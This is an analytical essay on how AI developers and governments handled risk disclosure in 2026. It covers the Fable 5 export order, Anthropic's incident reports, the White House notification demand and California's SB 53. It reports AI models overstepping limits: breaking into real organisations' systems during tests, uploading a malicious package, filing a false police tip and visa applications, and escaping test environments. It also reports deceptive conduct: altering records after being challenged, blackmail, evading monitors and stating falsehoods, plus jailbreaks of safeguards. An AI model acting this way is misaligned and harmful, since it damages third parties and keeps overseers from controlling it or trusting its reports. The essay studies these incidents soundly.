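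Officials paid attention to the warnings. Anthropic had briefed agencies including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in advance, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

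### From the launch to the withdrawal of the order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic wrote at the launch that Fable could do serious damage without these safeguards. It also disclosed that they were imperfect. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, without finding one, but the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out.

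Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that his staff had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. Jassy added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. By the next morning at least five more companies had contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

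The order reached Anthropic at about 5:20 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for all customers.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often done so for chips bound for China, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

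On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and warned that its unpredictability confused markets.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

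David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on X the day after the order. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the weakness, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to his account, reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped to see Fable back on sale soon. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone could bypass its safeguards.

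Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the weakness exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. After two more weeks of work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, which every model Anthropic tested could also do.

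The two accounts are mostly compatible, although Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software maker Mozilla, wrote that both could not be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model because he thought the weakness trivial. According to Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, Politico reported that he turned down a request to withdraw it. It remains disputed whether he also refused to repair the weakness, and how serious it was.

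The public evidence on how serious the problem was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or from people it approached. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Officials may have had other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, which would at least explain the choice of export controls. Krikorian was right that nobody outside could settle the matter, because the government published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

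### Whether Anthropic talked itself into the order

The Financial Times analysed official statements, social media posts and articles by AI companies or their chief executives. It found that five in every 1,000 words Anthropic used in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

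This measures vocabulary, so an essay calling for regulation raises the figure without disclosing anything about a model, and a test result written in technical language may hardly affect it. The rate also depends on what else a company publishes. If a company uses 500 such words in 100,000, its rate is five per 1,000. If it then publishes another 700,000 words of product news containing none of them, the rate falls to about 0.6, although it has withdrawn no warning. Anthropic also spent the spring in a legal fight over restrictions on its models, which gave it more reason to use the word.

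There is better evidence that the warnings contributed. An administration official told Politico that a company could not say its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out. *The Munition in Every Press Release*, a commentary on the order, argues that Commerce was improvising with a weak legal basis and could rely on Anthropic's own descriptions of a capability that needed restricting. The digital rights group EFF, which opposed the order, also thought Anthropic had fed public anxiety about Mythos.

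But Anthropic made its most alarming claims in April, and the order came two months later, the day after Jassy's call. So the warnings were not enough by themselves to prompt the order, though they may have affected how officials read Amazon's report. Other models could do what the report described, but the government restricted none of them. Officials who had heard since April that this class of model was dangerous might well have treated a weakness as an emergency when they would have considered it routine in another model.

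OpenAI's experience suggests that a quieter company would not have escaped attention. OpenAI used risk-related words about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet on 26 June it announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic refused a request, and its relations with the administration were far worse, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk only months earlier. Amazon's report, Amodei's refusal and that history explain the order better than the warnings do, though the warnings probably made it easier to justify.

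### The charge that warnings are marketing

Sacks also accused Anthropic of marketing Mythos as a cyber weapon, according to The AI Daily Brief. *Against credulous AI hype*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising to customers and investors. The day after the government lifted the controls, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings were "pure hype".

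Two days after Fable's launch, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to use it in an attack. To assess the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found that sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good had often compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

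The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Epoch found that the serious vulnerabilities of 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people may simply have searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Even so, Epoch concluded that the capabilities "aren't just" hype, and that if they became widely available, defenders would have to repair software much faster.

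Accurate warnings can also benefit the companies that issue them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, says the companies stood to gain public favour, influence over the rules, and a reputation for caution just before they sold shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of threats to humanity also distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as its use in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The restricted release could also bring in revenue. After the free credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, more than twice the later price of Fable.

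Sceptics can also point to how quickly Anthropic changed its mind. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Fable was released less than three months after the April announcement. Either the company had solved a hard problem quickly or the danger was smaller than it had suggested. Anthropic's own description of the problem, making safeguards both strong and precise, provides a partial answer. Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise, because Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests. The company also doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch.

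Commercial motives probably affected how loudly Anthropic advertised the danger and when. But an official who dismissed the April warnings as marketing would have been wrong about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws and only partly right about its ability to find them. Marketing also does not explain why the company published the misalignment findings in the same card.

### System cards before and after June

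If the order had discouraged Anthropic from disclosing risks, its next system cards should have contained less information, particularly about hacking and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, too early to show an effect. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can be compared with the April card.

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
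|---|---|---|
| Length | About 245 pages | More than 200 pages |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident whether the model reaches the company's threshold | Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Very low, but higher than before | Low, raised from very low |
| Unflattering behaviour | Rare forbidden actions, a few of them apparently concealed | Readier to assert falsehoods on instruction; escaped a test environment |
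| Harmful requests and safety when operating a computer | In an appendix | Two of the card's seven areas |

The September card is somewhat shorter, but its conclusions are more alarming and more firmly stated. Hacking still has its own section. The last row probably reflects only that Fable was on general sale and Mythos Preview was not. As with the 2025 cards, greater capability and new laws could have hidden a chilling effect, so the comparison does not prove that the order had none. The April card is also an imperfect baseline because the Pentagon had already punished the company by then.

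OpenAI disclosed in its autumn overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor, so there is no obvious retreat from disclosure there either. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 is more consistent with a chilling effect, since it came out within weeks of the order and used milder wording about biology. But the order concerned hacking, so it is hard to see why it would have changed what xAI wrote about biology.

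Public warnings had grown stronger by September, when the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their own models dangerous and asking for regulation and independent tests before release. They made some of these statements at the United Nations. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both responses repeated the accusation of 2025, although the same administration had shut down a model over its dangers three months earlier.

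Disclosure to officials changed more clearly. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and share reports on misuse before publishing them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, so the promises were not wholly voluntary. Anthropic can still publish its reports, but officials who read them in advance can ask for changes, and outsiders might not find out.

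The government itself may have become more secretive. Krikorian wrote that, while carrying out the order, the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing. If so, the experts best placed to judge whether Amazon's finding justified the shutdown could not publish.

### Predictions of greater secrecy

The order showed every developer that it could lose its best product in an evening. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid, an economist at Deutsche Bank, warned that customers cannot rely on something the government might switch off. This raises r, the term in the earlier calculation for the harm a developer expects from hostility. Anthropic's immediate loss may have been smaller than it looked, because the models were expensive to run and the company was offering Fable to many subscribers at no extra charge.

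It is less clear how a developer would try to avoid such a loss. It could say less about its models' hacking abilities, though OpenAI's reticence did not prevent government involvement with GPT-5.6. It could comply sooner when officials ask it to withdraw a model, which would not necessarily reduce disclosure. Or it could let fewer outsiders examine its models before release, since the trouble began with another company's research. That would be the most damaging response, because outside tests are the main check on what a developer says about itself. Anthropic instead opened a new programme for researchers to report weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

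One person quoted in WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* guessed that rivals probably had similar capabilities and were "holding them in reserve" after seeing how the government had treated Anthropic. This is conjecture, and companies also hold models back because they are unfinished or too expensive to run. The guess would be hard to check because the 2023 commitments required reports only on publicly released models, which allowed a developer to publish nothing about a dangerous model it kept to itself.

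## Incident reports and the White House demand for notification, autumn 2026

Between July and October 2026 Anthropic published a series of reports about Claude models that had broken into real computer systems or misused real websites, mostly during tests. In October the White House told AI companies to report such incidents immediately. That month officials complained that Anthropic had reported too slowly, which gives developers a reason to report early. But a senator also complained that Anthropic's chief executive was spreading panic, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

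### The first reports, July and August

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In response, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. In each, testers had told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

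Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, along with Irregular, the outside partner that had built the tests. When it published its report on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic also told the operators of PyPI, a public library of Python software to which one of the models had uploaded a malicious package. The report mentions no government agency among those the company notified.

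Anthropic could probably have kept these incidents secret, since even the victims did not know about them. It looked for them because its rival OpenAI had published first, so developers can evidently learn openness from one another as well as caution. Anthropic also urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). It is unclear whether the earlier reports prompted these two confirmations.

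On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute also published an incident report. During the institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time. The broadcaster KRDO reported the institute's finding that the agent tried to persuade people to run malicious code and, after someone challenged its actions, altered earlier records. Anthropic responded that the institute had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions". Here a government body disclosed an accident in its own testing, and the developer had no say in whether the public heard of it.

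### The September correction

In July Anthropic had described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Further analysis suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers re-ran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

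The September report also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had missed it in its July search because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of records. The company found the incident in August while assembling material for METR, the evaluator it had engaged to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The correction made Anthropic look worse, so it is evidence against a chilling effect. That evidence is weakened because Anthropic had agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, and METR could have found the same problems. An outside investigation like this raises p, the harm a developer suffers when others notice it withholding something.

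Anthropic attributed the mistake in July partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited its first analysis. A government that demands immediate reports should therefore expect some to be wrong. If a developer expects officials to treat a later correction as proof of dishonesty, it will either delay its first report or say very little in it.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

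Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less severe behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It did not name the organisations involved because they had asked it not to and naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

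In the best-known case, Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the model filled in a Philadelphia police form with a made-up sighting connected to an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September.

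| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | From April | By 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| 20 visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the department |

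The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and nine days after someone at Anthropic first learned of it. In July the company had taken only three days to notify the organisations it had harmed. The slower pace in October is consistent with nervousness about officials, since some of the affected organisations were now government agencies and the company had already been through the Pentagon dispute and the export order. It is also consistent with the company treating a spam-filtered web form as less urgent than stolen passwords. The White House's rebuke cannot explain the delay, because it came afterwards.

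### The statement of 9 October

In mid-September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were meeting stubborn political resistance in Washington. Less than four weeks later the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, issued a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full. The task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. It told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the affected organisations and the public.

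The demand for notification pushed developers to disclose incidents, but the rest of the statement was less encouraging to anyone thinking of coming forward. The task force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said it expected companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its staff intended the model to apply for visas. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

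Philadelphia police objected both to the false tip and to the delay in reporting it. Bot Mutiny reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", while the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applied the word to the model's behaviour. In the part of their statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said companies must stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Both objections were reasonable, because investigators could have spent time on the tip if the website had not marked it as spam.

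Two weeks later an unnamed official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball". Curi (2026) explained in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents involving government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had completed its reviews.

The accusation depends on what Amodei knew at the time. Curi's article links to an Axios story about the gathering dated 29 September, a day after Anthropic reportedly found the false tip. Amodei may not have heard of it, or may have known too little to tell a president anything useful. Anthropic's defence is weaker for the following week. Working out why a model misbehaved can take weeks, but a police department can be told quickly by telephone that a tip is false. A company can notify the victim first and finish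 its review afterwards, as Anthropic had done in July.

### Punishing delay and punishing content

An official can punish a developer for reporting something late, or for what it reported, including for saying anything alarming at all. The two can sound alike in a news story, but the first encourages a company to come forward and the second discourages it.

Suppose the criticism that follows a prompt report does a developer 5 units of harm, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported incident. If they discover it, the developer faces the same criticism plus a penalty of 15 for concealment. The expected harm from silence is then 2 (a tenth of 20), so the developer stays silent. To make reporting the better choice, officials would have to raise the penalty above 45 or reduce the harm from criticism from 5 to 1. With the reduced criticism, reporting would do 1 unit of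 harm and silence an expected 1.6, so the original penalty would be enough. Threats against developers that report late therefore work much better when officials treat those that report promptly gently.

Outsiders seem unlikely to discover these incidents unless the developer reports them. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and Philadelphia police found the false tip in their records only after the company told them about it.

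The effect of the penalty also depends on when officials start counting the delay. If they count from the day of the incident, a company that finds a two-month-old incident in its logs incurs the penalty by reporting it. In the example, the loss from reporting would then be 20 instead of 5, and the safest policy would be never to search old logs. If officials count from the day of discovery, the company can avoid the penalty by reporting at once, although it still gains nothing by searching. The police complaint combined the two periods. The task force's phrase "delayed notification" suggests counting from discovery, but the statement does not define it.

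Other officials objected to what AI executives were saying. In early October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei complaining of his "panic-inducing commentary" and saying his instinct was to "wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that the industry was tripping over its own shoelaces trying to sell the value of AI to the public. Curi summarised the mood among lawmakers and White House advisers, in her own words rather than those of any official in her article, as a wish that AI executives would shut up and build their products safely.

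The demands are compatible if officials want prompt, factual reports of incidents and fewer speeches about catastrophe. Moreno complained about commentary, and a developer could satisfy him while still reporting every incident. Some of the irritation, however, was about the publication of incidents. Curi wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI habitually released news on Friday nights and in weekend blog posts, and that regulators were unsure why. The companies might be trying to correct damaging stories quietly before selling shares to the public, or their teams might be inexperienced in dealing with Washington. A source familiar with conversations in congressional offices said such posts only made everyone wake up on Monday thinking "these guys are awful, we've had enough".

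The timing complaint has some merit, since Anthropic published the October report on Friday. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the company had told the police two days earlier that it would publish that day. A company ordered to disclose immediately also cannot wait for a more convenient day.

Democrats were also unhappy, for different reasons. Representative Ro Khanna of California told Curi that the public could not trust billionaires to make decisions about its safety. A developer facing all these complaints cannot easily tell which official will matter when the next contract or investigation comes up. If it gives most weight to the officials who can hurt it, it will probably report incidents to the executive branch quickly and describe them to the public as blandly as it can.

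### Gaps in the mandate

The task force set no penalty for ignoring its demand. It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but such documents usually record intentions rather than create legally enforceable duties. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had shown earlier in the year that the government had other ways to punish a company, but the government did not tie any of them to late notification. A vague threat may frighten a cautious company more than a fixed fine would, but a bolder company may ignore it.

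The statement also did not define an incident. A definition that covered every time a model gets around a restriction would include Claude's use of link-shortening services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, mentions that models had exploited various faults in its closed test environments without compromising anything outside them. Engineers learn a great deal from such near misses, but officials who asked for all of them might receive thousands of trivial reports. A bill that Anthropic proposed in October defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. Almost everything the company reported in 2026 falls between these two definitions. Anthropic had promised in September to set its own criteria for what it would report and when. Unless the government sets a threshold, each developer's criteria will determine what officials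 hear about, apart from the some reporting that state laws require.

The task force also did not explain who would see the reports. It wanted full transparency towards the public, but Anthropic had left out names partly because the affected organisations asked it to. The task force's leaders were not neutral either. Its co-chairs included Emil Michael, whose memorandum had cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Curi reported that the commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation may be unrelated to these incidents, but a company's lawyers would still want to know whether a report to the task force could reach the commission's investigators.

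The task force's most important omission, for a developer, was a safe harbour, a rule that shields people who report a problem from some or all of the penalties for it. American aviation authorities offer pilots limited protection of this kind. The task force told companies to repair all damage and cooperate with law enforcement, but offered nothing in return for coming forward. Officials could still have added a safe harbour in late October, when the administration was developing its reporting process with Anthropic's help and the industry was asking for clearer instructions.

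On 23 October, two weeks after the rebuke, Anthropic released its assessment of the British incident alongside an independent report. This is weak evidence of its willingness to disclose risks. The AI Security Institute had made the incident public in August and Anthropic had announced the assessment in September, so cancelling it would have attracted attention. A developer reporting a newly found incident that no outsider knew about would be stronger evidence.

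### The cryptography statement of December

On 5 December the two companies that officials had criticised most in October published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). In it they said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and their public statement did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both said they would complete their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

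Security is a good reason for the secrecy, because nobody can replace the cryptography in banks, telephones and government networks in a week. A published method would help attackers long before most defenders had replaced theirs. The advance warning apparently allowed officials to act. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, gave the public confirmation from outside the companies that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026).

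What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld also suggests that fear of officials was not their main motive. They announced their conclusion but withheld the instructions, whereas a company worried about another complaint of panic-inducing commentary would have hidden the conclusion. The announcement was unsettling, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

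The statement disclosed so little that a hospital or a small bank could not tell which of its systems to replace first, and independent cryptographers could not check the assurance that there was no immediate threat. The public learned from the Financial Times that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Because officials heard first, they may have influenced the statement's wording or date without leaving any public trace. Even without official hostility, such limited disclosure makes the public's knowledge depend on what companies and governments agree to release.

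On balance the December statement looks like responsible handling. It is weak evidence about how misalignment findings would be handled, because a government has an obvious reason to be grateful for news of a broken cipher, whereas a model that files false police reports mainly embarrasses its developer. The companies could make their secrecy easier to check by publishing cryptographic hashes of the withheld work, as Anthropic did for software flaws in April, provided the hash function is not one of the algorithms they have weakened. Their security reason for withholding the methods will weaken as other organisations adopt the new standards, and it will no longer be enough once most of the internet has moved.

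## Disclosure required by law, and what developers may still withhold

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish some of what they used to publish by choice. Hostility from officials should discourage disclosure less when the law requires it. But the law requires only part of what a system card contains, and companies can have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with officials.

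### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

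| What a large developer must provide | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| A transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | No later than release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
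| A report of a critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days after discovery |
| A warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries about internal use through a records request. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

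California's rules on incidents avoid two problems with the White House's demand for immediate notification. The deadlines run from discovery, so a company that finds an old incident in its logs can still report it on time, and a company that learns more later may amend its first report. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's false murder tip and visa applications almost certainly do not qualify, and its break-ins during hacking tests probably do not either. California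 therefore probably did not require anyone to report the incidents that angered federal officials in October.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice divide information between officials and the public differently. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), written before the New York bill was enacted, the bill would have required developers to publish a safety protocol with redactions and let the state's attorney general and homeland security division request the full text. California's SB 53 gives officials no such explicit right. Under the European code, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act,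 the detailed report on a model goes to the regulator, the AI Office, and the public is entitled to a summary at most. The European regulator may therefore know more about a model than California's officials do, while the Californian public has a firmer right to a report on every release.

### What the law leaves out of a system card

A system card can serve as the transparency report. For a large developer, it must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The law encourages developers to disclose more but does not require it.

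SB 53 clearly requires developers to disclose results like Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon. It does not require them to disclose results like Claude Opus 4's blackmail, because although the law lists extortion by an unsupervised model among the crimes that could lead to catastrophe, threatening to expose one engineer's affair does far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Opus 4 is a harder case. A developer would have to mention that Apollo had tested the model, but could probably leave out the advice unless it was part of an assessment under the developer's framework.

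Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5.1 more readily states falsehoods when instructed to would also be voluntary, as would everything in the card about the model's welfare. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors is closer to what the law requires. A developer's framework must cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight while the company is using it internally, but the developer sends the summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI might therefore have to report such a problem to California but not to its customers.

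The law relies on tests the developer plans in advance, so it is poorly suited to unexpected model behavior. Developers' frameworks were unlikely to include a test of whether Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. A developer can also remove a category of risk from its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule discourages false reassurance but does not stop developers from staying silent about risks.

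The gap is especially wide for models that a company uses to do its own research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a developer should disclose about such use. They proposed that developers report, for example, how long these models work without human direction and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They acknowledged that admitting to high autonomy or weak oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny, and that publishing only summaries would not remove this risk. A company's view of its regulators is therefore likely to influence what it volunteers.

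### Whether official attitudes still matter

Officials' attitudes matter much less for the parts of a card that the law requires. A large developer that released a frontier model and published the card weeks later, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now risk a penalty. It could still try to claim an exception for models given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate them. Google might have tried this for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that would be hard to argue for a model open to every free user. A legal duty also partly protects the developer from criticism, because it is harder to accuse a company of fear-mongering over a summary that the law required.

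But the fine is small compared with the harm a hostile government can do. The maximum, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. If a developer saw a one-in-a-hundred chance that disclosing a finding would lose it a contract the size of Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, its expected loss would be $2 million, twice the maximum fine for withholding the finding. Most companies would still obey, but the fine would not be the main reason, since being caught breaking a safety law would also damage their reputation.

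Federal officials can also weaken disclosure duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The White House had already supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the terms of a defence contract could override a duty to publish. A developer that distrusts Washington also cannot count on California to withhold its incident reports from federal officials, because the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government after giving strong consideration to trade secrets and security.

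The law affects whether a company publishes a card more than how frank the card is. A company can comply with a short, bland summary that leaves out the surprising results officials dislike.

### Alleged breaches in 2026

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. SB 53 can turn such a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because it penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework. This makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in future versions of their frameworks.

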